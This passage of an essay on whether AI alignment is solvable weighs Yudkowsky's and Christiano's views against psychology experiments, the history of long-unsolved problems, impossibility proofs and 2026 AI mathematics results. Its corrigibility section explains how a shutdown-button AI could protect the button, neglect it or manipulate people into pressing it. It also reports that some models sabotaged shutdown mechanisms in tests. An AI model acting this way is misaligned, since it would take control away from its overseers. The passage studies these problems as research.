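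The experiment does not provide a correction factor. "All other problems" should have received 47% because the experimenters had removed three important branches, and nobody knows how many important branches are missing from a list of alignment plans. People who have already allowed generously for unlisted solutions have no reason to raise their estimate again just because most people's estimates are too low.

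### Why a described possibility seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A person who judges whether hypothesis A or hypothesis B is true considers how much evidence comes to mind for each. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are these amounts of support, the judged probability of A is

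*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A more detailed description usually brings more to mind. Suppose "AI causes a disaster" and "AI does not cause a disaster" each have a support of 3, so the judged probability of disaster is 50%. Someone then breaks the disaster into five separate routes, each with a support of 1. Disaster now has a total support of 5, so its judged probability rises to 5/8, or about 63%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

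Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average probability of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

People might give a possibility more weight because they assume the experimenter had a reason to mention it. To check this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the average estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

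Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" lists more than forty reasons to expect disaster. Support theory predicts that a reader who compares this list with the bare possibility that somebody will find a solution will think disaster more likely than if she had considered both outcomes in equally general terms. The theory predicts the opposite effect for someone who reads a detailed plan for making AI safe and thinks of its failure only as "something goes wrong".

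The way an author divides a list also affects how important its items seem. *Fault Trees* reports that people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two branches, whereas extra detail within the branches had only a small effect. A reader of "AGI Ruin" should therefore check whether several items describe the same difficulty, and count those as one.

A detailed list can make people's estimates more accurate. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States at the time had natural causes, so the students who gave 73% were closer to the truth than those who gave 58%. The longer description reminded them of possibilities they would otherwise have neglected. Support theory predicts that a list of dangers will raise a reader's estimate of the chance of disaster, but her first estimate may have been too low. To find out, she has to check the evidence for each item.

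Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge the probability of a single case. A funder could therefore ask both men how many of a hundred fields in the position of alignment research would succeed. She should ask them to describe the successes in as much detail as the failures, since they would still tend to underestimate whichever outcome they described in less detail.

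### Whether people can sense that a solution is near

Researchers also judge a problem by whether they feel they are making progress. In 1987 the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested how reliable that feeling is. They gave people algebra problems, which people solve step by step, and insight puzzles, which people usually solve by suddenly seeing the problem in a new way. Every fifteen seconds, the participants rated how close they felt to the answer.

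The ratings rose gradually as people approached the solution to an algebra problem, but on the insight puzzles they stayed low until shortly before the answer came and then jumped. Participants could predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight puzzles. In an experiment published the year before, Metcalfe had found that a growing feeling of closeness on an insight puzzle tended to precede a wrong answer.

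People sometimes sense a solution they cannot yet name. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people pairs of three-word groups. In one group of each pair, all three words went with the same fourth word, as "playing", "credit" and "report" go with "card". The words in the other group had no such link. Participants who could not find the fourth word still picked the group that had one more often than expected by chance.

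Quick judgements of whether a puzzle can be solved are less dependable. In 2019 Tirza Lauterman and Rakefet Ackerman gave people puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes, some of which they had made unsolvable by moving the shapes around. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether each puzzle was solvable, and later worked on it for as long as they liked. Their first impressions depended partly on how difficult the original puzzle had been, although this had nothing to do with whether it had been made unsolvable. The impressions also predicted how long people kept working. A person who wrongly judges a problem unsolvable is therefore likely to stop early and miss the evidence that would have corrected her.

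### From puzzles to research

Laboratory puzzles take minutes and have answers the experimenter knows, whereas Yudkowsky's judgement rests on more than twenty years of work, so errors that people make in a few seconds are weak evidence about it. The fault-tree results are more relevant, because experienced mechanics made the error on a subject they knew well. But the faults missing from the page were familiar to the mechanics, while nobody has ever seen an unlisted solution to alignment. People may neglect such a solution even more, or they may allow for it deliberately, as Christiano does, and these experiments can't show which is more common among researchers.

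The results on insight matter only as far as alignment is an insight problem. Yudkowsky's own example, the simple function that took decades to replace the sigmoid, suggests it may partly be one. If alignment needs ideas of that kind, his feeling that the field is nowhere near a solution is weak evidence that none will come soon. The feeling is better evidence if alignment needs a long series of steps, because people can usually tell when they are not making progress on such steps.

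Even if an idea came suddenly, turning it into a solution would take gradual work. Researchers would have to develop it, test it on weaker systems, persuade developers that it was sound and build it into the most capable AI. People can judge their progress on much of this work, as they can when solving algebra problems. If the deadline is close, the amount of work left is a reason for pessimism, even if the idea could arrive tomorrow.

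Christiano's side should be equally wary of its sense that a solution is close. A researcher who feels that his method is nearly working may be right if he is improving it in measurable steps. If the method still lacks its central idea, Metcalfe's results suggest that he may be about to make a mistake. Christiano's hopes for adversarial training in 2019 involved both situations. Testers can measure a model's improvement under conditions they can produce, but a feeling of getting closer to handling the conditions they can't produce deserves little weight until somebody has an idea for how to do it.

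## What became of problems that had long resisted solution

Yudkowsky and Christiano both need some idea of how often people solve a problem that everyone so far has failed to solve. Famous stories from the history of science are a poor guide, because people mostly retell the ones with surprising endings. It is safer to take a whole list of problems and tally the outcomes.

### The half-life of a conjecture

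In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected the mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed but no one has yet proved or refuted. The group recorded when each one appeared and when, if ever, mathematicians settled it, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open halves about every 117 years.

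The method includes conjectures that are still open, because leaving them out would make mathematicians look much faster at settling conjectures than they are. For each age, it takes the conjectures that lasted that long and calculates the share that mathematicians settled at that age. A conjecture that has been open for eighty years counts as eighty years without a solution.

A half-life of 117 years means that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, or 6% each decade. The best-fitting curve is exponential, so the chance is the same whether a conjecture has been open for ten years or a hundred. Under the Lindy effect, the longer a conjecture had been open, the longer it would be expected to remain open. The conjectures that survive longest are presumably harder, but growth in the number of mathematicians and improvements in their methods may have roughly offset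 this.

If alignment were a typical conjecture, it would have a 6% chance of being solved within ten years. That is close to the 7% from Davidson's method and far below the 85% from one version of Sevilla and Erdil's. There are two reasons to put the chance above 6%. AI developers could use any method that worked, whereas a mathematician has to answer one exact question. Alignment also has several hundred full-time researchers, probably more than most conjectures ever had.

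Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make conjectures seem to get solved faster than they do. People may also take more notice of especially hard conjectures, which would have the opposite effect. The end of the curve is based on few cases.

### Hilbert's list of 1900

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems that he thought mathematicians should work on in the coming century. He chose them without knowing which would be solved. The table gives the usual count of their outcomes, which predates the AI results of 2026.

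| Outcome | Number | Hilbert's numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, by general agreement | 9 | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Settled in part, or only on some readings | 9 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 |
| Open | 3 | 8, 13, 16 |
| Too vague to settle | 2 | 4, 23 |

If the half-life is 117 years, mathematicians should have settled about 12 of Hilbert's 23 problems by now. They have settled between 9 and 18, depending on how strictly we count, so the two records roughly agree. The records are not fully independent, since Wikipedia's conjectures include some of Hilbert's problems.

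For three of Hilbert's problems, mathematicians proved that what he asked for is impossible, at least by the means he had in mind. The tenth asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that none exists. The first asked for a proof of a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The second asked for a proof that arithmetic contains no contradiction, and Gödel showed that no such proof is possible within arithmetic itself.

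About one in eight of Hilbert's problems turned out to be unsolvable in the form he wanted. Mathematicians learned this from a proof in each case, and seventy years of failed attempts on the tenth problem would not have established that it was unsolvable.

Hilbert wanted problems that were difficult but not completely out of reach, which probably raised the share that mathematicians could solve. Christiano concedes that nobody chose the alignment problem in this way.

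Even Hilbert misjudged which of three such problems would be solved first. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled hearing him say in a lecture around 1920 that he expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved the last of these in 1930, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

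### Rutherford, Szilard and the forgotten pessimists

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit their target that the beam used far more energy than the collisions released.

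Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way round this obstacle. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each splitting atom could set off others, and nobody would need a beam. He applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work. His experiments failed to find one, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that secrecy was no longer necessary. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor.

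Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong to extend his verdict to every other method. Szilard had the correct idea, yet he nearly gave up just before the missing piece appeared. Neither man could tell from the earlier failures how near the solution was.

Writers on failed predictions often cite Rutherford alongside the experts who dismissed powered flight. Such collections do not show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts called 1,000 projects hopeless and were wrong about 50 of them. If half of their mistakes become famous, but only one in 200 of their correct verdicts does, the famous cases will consist of 25 mistakes and about five correct verdicts. Someone who knew only those cases would conclude that experts are wrong five times in six, when the actual rate in this example is one in twenty.

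Few people collect cases in which a problem was judged unsolvable and the judgement was right. One example is the Paris Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1775 that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. No one has ever built one that works.

Pessimism about earthquake prediction has also held up for decades, although no law of physics is known to rule prediction out. In the 1980s, American seismologists forecast that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, because earlier ones had come about every 22 years. They installed instruments throughout the area to detect warning signs. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning. Chinese officials did evacuate the city of Haicheng before an earthquake in 1975, but a burst of smaller shocks had alerted them. The following year, officials gave no warning before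 an earthquake at Tangshan killed more than 240,000 people.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them, and in August 2026 he listed 652 as open. From these he chose 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that he looked for the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and that each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most of the 68 had received a great deal of attention for decades. Like Hilbert's list, the set was complete before anyone knew which problems people would solve.

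Epoch AI's test gives each AI system one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and four other systems solved none.

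Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. Each of those solutions cost more than $300, so its earlier failures may have been due to the budget. Even so, six of its ten attempts on these three conjectures failed, as did all 172 of its attempts on other conjectures in the set.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions and 51 were still open, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 included at least twelve that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's attempts, and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month. At the rate Bergal found, mathematicians would have settled about 0.1 of the 68 in three months. Her sample is different, but that is unlikely to explain a 170-fold gap.

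### OpenAI's manuscripts and their verification

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if the claims are correct, it fully solved at least 6% of them. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

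OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

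A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone must still check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the released results. In Epoch AI's test, people fix the formal statement beforehand and a program rejects any proof of a different one, so its results are more reliable.

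In September OpenAI announced one of its most prominent results, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute called the problem "apparently" solved, pending review. Researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

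In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Such a proof is part of another Millennium problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. If he is right, the computer-checked proof solves an easier problem than the official one.

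### What the old failures measured

Mathematicians had never worked much on some of the problems that AI systems solved. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems among them were obscure and had been forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. So a problem can stay open for fifty years simply because few people have tried it.

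A few "open" problems already had solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers said that an earlier model, GPT-5, had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers withdrew the claim.

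Neither explanation applies to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians had written many papers on it and obtained partial results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved it. An earlier Scientific American article had described AI as "still nowhere near" solving major open problems.

The solutions can also be cheap. In August OpenAI published results on ten open problems, most of them far from Erdős's subjects. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the computation needed to find them at roughly $2,000. We can't infer the cost of solving a typical open problem from this, because the paper does not report how many problems the model failed to solve. Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complains that with AI mathematics "Successes are announced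 and failures are not." Rutherford's mistake is famous because of the same selection effect.

AI systems sometimes solve problems with approaches that nobody had made work. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution relied on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that within days related techniques solved other important problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

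The chance *s* that an attempt succeeds on a solvable problem depends on who makes it and with what tools. A century of failures by people may show that *s* is tiny for people, but it is weak evidence about *s* for a system that can search more of the literature and combine more techniques. Bergal's half-life is also weak evidence about such systems, because AI Impacts collected the data before they existed.

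Past failures to solve a problem are still some evidence that it is hard. Three-quarters of the problems in Epoch AI's set were open at the end of October, and OpenAI's model apparently left most of its 4,000 problems unsolved. A problem that is hard for people is probably harder than average for an AI system too, though people and AI systems may differ a good deal in which problems they find hardest.

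MIRI's failures on alignment are therefore mainly evidence about what a small group of people could do without strong AI systems to help them. This supports Christiano's hope that such systems will find what people could not. Yudkowsky can reply that even if AI systems are better at finding solutions, those solutions must still work on the first critical try.

### Answers that nobody can check

An AI system's failed attempt to prove a theorem wastes only time and money. The system can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes the check, so its success depends much more on its best attempt than on its average one.

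An unreliable test removes most of this advantage. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 methods for aligning a superintelligence and ten of them are sound. A perfect test would accept only those ten. A test that accepts 90% of the sound methods and 5% of the others would accept nine sound methods and about 50 unsound ones. A developer who picked one of the accepted methods at random would have a 15% chance of getting a sound one. Generating 10,000 proposals of the same quality would leave that chance at 15%. Researchers could raise it only with better proposals or a better test.

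Solutions are hard to check even in much of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the First Proof project had thirty expert referees grade 39 submissions of AI proofs written in ordinary language. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague could not make sense of a manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

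Fermi's team could test its reactor safely by withdrawing the control rods a little at a time and measuring the neutrons, because it could push the rods back in. Alignment researchers have no such way to test an AI system that could overpower them.

Researchers can reliably check some questions in alignment, such as whether a particular input makes a model misbehave or whether a theorem about a simplified AI system holds. The results of 2026 give good reason to expect faster progress on these questions, but much less reason to expect that AI systems will show whether a model's good behaviour would survive Soares's sharp left turn, because researchers have no agreed test for that.

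## Telling a flaw in one plan from an obstacle to every plan

Even if AI systems propose thousands of methods for aligning a superintelligence, the extra proposals help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose a funder thinks each plan of a certain type has an independent 5% chance of working, provided that no obstacle blocks the whole type. Fifty such plans would then have a 92% chance of including at least one that works. If she becomes 90% sure that such an obstacle exists, that chance falls to about 9%, and five hundred plans would raise it only to 10%.

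A sound argument that every plan faces the same obstacle should therefore persuade her much more than another failed plan would. But an unsound argument can be just as persuasive as a sound one. Mathematicians and physicists have often claimed to find such obstacles, and some of the claims are old enough that we now know whether they were right.

### The Paris Academy and the circle

Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Between 1686 and 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris received more than three hundred papers on the subject, many of them from amateurs. On 3 May 1775 the academicians voted to stop examining such papers, as they also did with papers on perpetual motion (Jacob, 2005, *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*). The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans,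 who gave π as 256/81, or about 3.16, and thought the square root of a number was one eighth of it.

Nobody had proved the task impossible, but the academicians had been convinced for decades that it was. The Academy's volume for 1701 remarks that if geometers dared to judge without absolute proof, they would all have declared it impossible long ago.

In 1775 the Academy gave four reasons for its refusal. The first was that James Gregory and Isaac Newton had proved a related task impossible. The second was that in seventy years criticism had not changed the authors' minds. The Academy also said that a rumour of large government rewards was attracting new authors, and that the obsession was ruining families. Jacob finds little support for the last reason, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably.

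The related task was to find an algebraic formula for the area of any slice of a circle. According to *17th century arguments for the impossibility* (Lützen 2014), informed people thought Newton had settled this, but the area of the whole circle was still an open question. A general method can be impossible even when one case is easy. For example, nobody can trisect every angle with compass and straightedge, but a right angle is easy to trisect. Christiaan Huygens had already complained that Gregory's argument, even if sound, would show only that one particular method could not square the circle.

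So the academicians had no proof of a common obstacle, but they did not need one to stop reading. Good geometers had mostly given up looking, and a Jesuit mathematician wrote in 1740 that the people still trying barely knew Euclid. Their failures were strong evidence that the next paper from the same kind of author would fail too, though only weak evidence that no solution existed. After three hundred failures, Laplace's rule would give that paper a 1 in 302 chance of success.

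Refuting the papers one by one also took a lot of work. When an author named Clerget proposed a value for π that was right to six decimal places, the academician François Nicole used a polygon with 24,576 sides to show that it was too large. Clerget replied that Nicole's figures were wrong. Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, the academician who later handled most of these papers, patiently tried to teach their authors, and Jacob thinks the ban came as late as it did largely because of him. Jeaurat took on other duties in 1775.

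A funder could use the same reasoning to stop reading alignment plans from a source that had sent her hundreds of bad ones, but it would not justify telling her best researchers to give up.

Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that no one can square the circle with a compass and straightedge. Every length that these tools can produce from a given unit is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation, and it follows that the side of the required square isn't either. His proof covers constructions nobody has thought of, because it uses a property shared by every length the tools can produce. It applies only to compass and straightedge, and the Greeks had already squared the circle with special curves such as the spiral.

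### Barriers to a proof about P and NP

In computer science, theorists have proved that whole classes of methods cannot settle their most famous open question, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A very large sudoku, for example, is easy to check but seems hard to fill in. If P equals NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it in half a century of trying. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) contrasts P versus NP with problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians have no comparable results about which techniques must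 fail.

The earliest of these results, by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay in 1975, concerns proofs that "relativize". An oracle is an imaginary helper that instantly answers one kind of question for a computer. A proof relativizes if it remains valid whichever oracle we give to every computer, as many proofs about computers do. Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof that relativizes would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

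In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a barrier to a common way of showing that a problem is hard, which they called natural proofs. A natural proof relies on a property that many functions have, that a computer can test for quickly, and that no easily computed function has. Such a test could also distinguish random functions from the functions that modern encryption uses to imitate them. If the encryption is secure, no such test exists, so the barrier depends on a cryptographic assumption, as *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) points out.

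Theorists have overcome one of these barriers on another question. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof of IP = PSPACE, a result about what a questioner can verify by interrogating an all-powerful but untrustworthy witness. Earlier work with oracles had shown that no relativizing proof could establish it. Shamir's proof does not seem to relativize, mainly because it constructs an explicit polynomial, according to *On P vs. NP, Geometric Complexity Theory, and the Flip I* (2007). In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle argument to cover such algebraic methods, and called the new barrier algebrization.

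Each barrier shows what a successful proof has to do differently. *On P vs. NP, Geometric Complexity Theory, Explicit Proofs* (2009) presents a technique, tested on an easier problem, that is meant to bypass all three barriers. Nobody has turned it into a proof that P and NP differ, so avoiding the known barriers is not enough.

The barriers have not made theorists less sure that P and NP differ. In polls by William Gasarch of the University of Maryland, 61% of researchers thought so in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, according to *Guess Which Way?* (2024), though Gasarch's own summary put the last figure at about 80%. Among respondents who, in his judgement, had thought about the problem a lot, the 2019 figure was 99%.

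These experts are confident, without a proof, that nobody will find a fast method for the hardest problems in NP. Past failures give them stronger evidence than Yudkowsky has. A fast method for any one of thousands of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. People in fields from logistics to chip design have looked for one for decades, and would have recognised it if they had found it. Alignment researchers have worked for less time on fewer approaches, and have no comparable way to recognise a success.

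### How quantum computers survive errors

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Many physicists doubted that anybody could build a useful one, because they expected errors to build up and ruin any long computation. A qubit, the unit of data in such a machine, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and slight outside disturbances damage it. Ordinary computers deal with errors by storing copies and comparing them. But physicists had proved in 1982 that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check for errors destroys the combination.

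This looked like an obstacle to every design, and it rested on a theorem. Shor avoided the obstacle in 1995 with a code that uses nine qubits to protect the data of one, and Andrew Steane independently did the same in 1996 with seven qubits.

A simpler code with three qubits shows how this works. It stores the combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ as *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩, so that the three qubits always agree. If a disturbance flips the first qubit, the state becomes *a*|100⟩ + *b*|011⟩. The machine measures whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without measuring the value of any single qubit. The answers are "no" and "yes" in both halves of the combination, so the machine can identify the first qubit as the faulty one and flip it back without revealing anything about *a* and *b*. The codes of Shor and Steane also correct a second kind of error that has no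 counterpart in ordinary computers.

The sceptics had wrongly assumed that a quantum computer must read its data to check them for errors. The no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state, still holds, but quantum error-correcting codes do not copy the data. One working code was enough to prove that quantum errors could be corrected.

The sceptics were right, though, that a large quantum computer would be hard to build. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond still called one the experimenter's nightmare. It took until 2023 for a team at Google to report that using more qubits to protect stored data made errors slightly rarer. In 2024 the team reported that each increase in the size of its code cut errors by about half. Someone who accepted Shor's idea could still have predicted that no one would build such a computer within ten years.

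### The search for a corrigible AI

Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down, goes against the nature of a system that pursues goals, because an AI cannot achieve much once somebody has switched it off. If he is right, this is a common obstacle, since it applies to almost any goal. In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a very simple version of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted a formula for its goals that would make it

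- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- not prevent anybody from pressing it;
- not press it or get somebody else to press it;
- make sure that any AI it builds obeys the button too;
- otherwise do its normal work well.

Suppose the AI expects to score 10 points by finishing its work. If shutting down scores 0, it gains by guarding the button. If shutting down scores 12, it gains by getting somebody to press it. Armstrong's remedy was to add a compensation, θ, to the score for shutting down:

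θ = (expected score from working if nobody presses the button) − (expected score from shutting down if somebody does)

If shutting down scores 0, θ is 10, and the AI expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. It no longer gains by preventing a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the wiring would lower its score by one point, it will let the wiring decay. For the same reason, it won't put effort into installing the button in another AI that it builds.

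The AI may even gain by getting the button pressed. Suppose its work is equally likely to be worth 20 points or nothing. If the AI can arrange for somebody to press the button whenever the work fails, the button goes unpressed only when the work is worth 20. The compensation for a press then rises to 20, and the AI expects 20 points instead of 10. Soares and his co-authors considered several formulas and could not show that any of them met all their requirements, but they did not prove that no formula could.

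Later researchers made progress by changing the assumptions. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an AI that is unsure what people want. It takes a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to let them. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that this approach can fail if the AI's assumptions about people are wrong. In 2019 Koen Holtman designed a safety layer that gives an AI a reason to protect its own shutdown mechanism. He proved that the layer works in a simplified model, provided that nothing in the AI's surroundings is powerful enough to break it.

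The philosopher Elliott Thornley then identified an assumption that much of the earlier work shared, that an agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. In 2024 he published proofs that agents meeting this and some other innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. He suggests dropping the assumption. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, but a person who cannot rank them may still be undecided after the raise. Similarly, an AI that has no ranking between an early and a late shutdown need not give anything up to change the time. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly this way. In 2025 Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University published a different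 design, which ranks deference to people strictly above the AI's task, and proved that it is corrigible in a formal model.

Developers do not build today's most capable AI systems using any of these formulas. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. They did so in up to 97% of trials in some settings, but the rate varied widely with the wording of the instructions. These results show that ordinary training does not reliably produce corrigibility, but the variation gives some reason to think that better training could.

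Christiano was right that MIRI's failure to find a formula is only weak evidence against corrigibility. A few people had tried a few formulas, and others later did better in simplified models. But this does not address Yudkowsky's reason for expecting failure, which would be just as strong if nobody had ever looked for a formula. Thornley's theorems support part of that reason and show where it might not apply. People still disagree about whether developers can train such preferences into a very capable AI, and whether it would keep them.

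Christiano is more hopeful about training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls animal breeding a better comparison for it than natural selection because developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to select for. He expects that people bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both traits across today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of those who were still friendly carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. Nobody has tried this, so these predictions are guesses.

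### A theorem about every program

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence even in principle, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. Part of his case rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever cause harm.

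No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. If such a checker existed, someone could write a new program that runs any given program inside a sealed simulation and causes harm as soon as that program finishes. The new program would cause harm exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

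The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but a developer only needs to check the program she builds, and she can design it to be easy to check. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Nayebi proves that nobody can decide in general whether an AI that an attacker has modified will stay corrigible, but he also describes a restricted class of cases in which a computer can check this efficiently.

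Yampolskiy identifies a serious practical difficulty. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly twenty person-years. Modern AI systems contain billions of numbers that were not arranged to make checking easier, and nobody can specify "safe" as precisely as the seL4 team specified its program. This supports Yudkowsky's forecast that people will not have a reliable check in time, but not the claim that one is impossible.

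### Results that people told MIRI were impossible

In his 2018 list of reasons for hope, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that MIRI had solved a surprisingly large number of problems that other researchers had called impossible even in principle. When a reader asked for examples, he named four. He thought a common cause of these mistakes was that people took Gödel's theorems to rule out more than they do.

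One of the four is logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including those nobody has proved or refuted, and improves these probabilities over time. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every statement of arithmetic, but an algorithm can give a statement a sensible probability without settling it. MIRI had hoped for serious progress on any of its main open problems within five years, and judged that this result made progress on two or three of them. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

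Bensinger did not name the doubters, so outsiders cannot check how carefully they had considered the problems. Another of his examples is a method that lets a system of formal logic reason about itself. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded MIRI, wrote that this result drew partly on its authors' earlier work, and called the study of such systems "venerable". Specialists in general probably had not thought the subject hopeless, then. Bensinger's examples are also all successes, and we would need to know how many of the problems that people told MIRI were impossible remain unsolved.

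### What to ask about a claimed obstacle

An outsider who cannot judge the technical argument can still put these questions to the person who makes it:

- **Which plans does it cover?** Someone who understands an obstacle should be able to describe a plan that would avoid it. Yudkowsky's argument against pivotal weak acts, for example, covers only AI systems with broad abilities. If a critic says that his objection applies to every possible plan, he needs something like Lindemann's proof.
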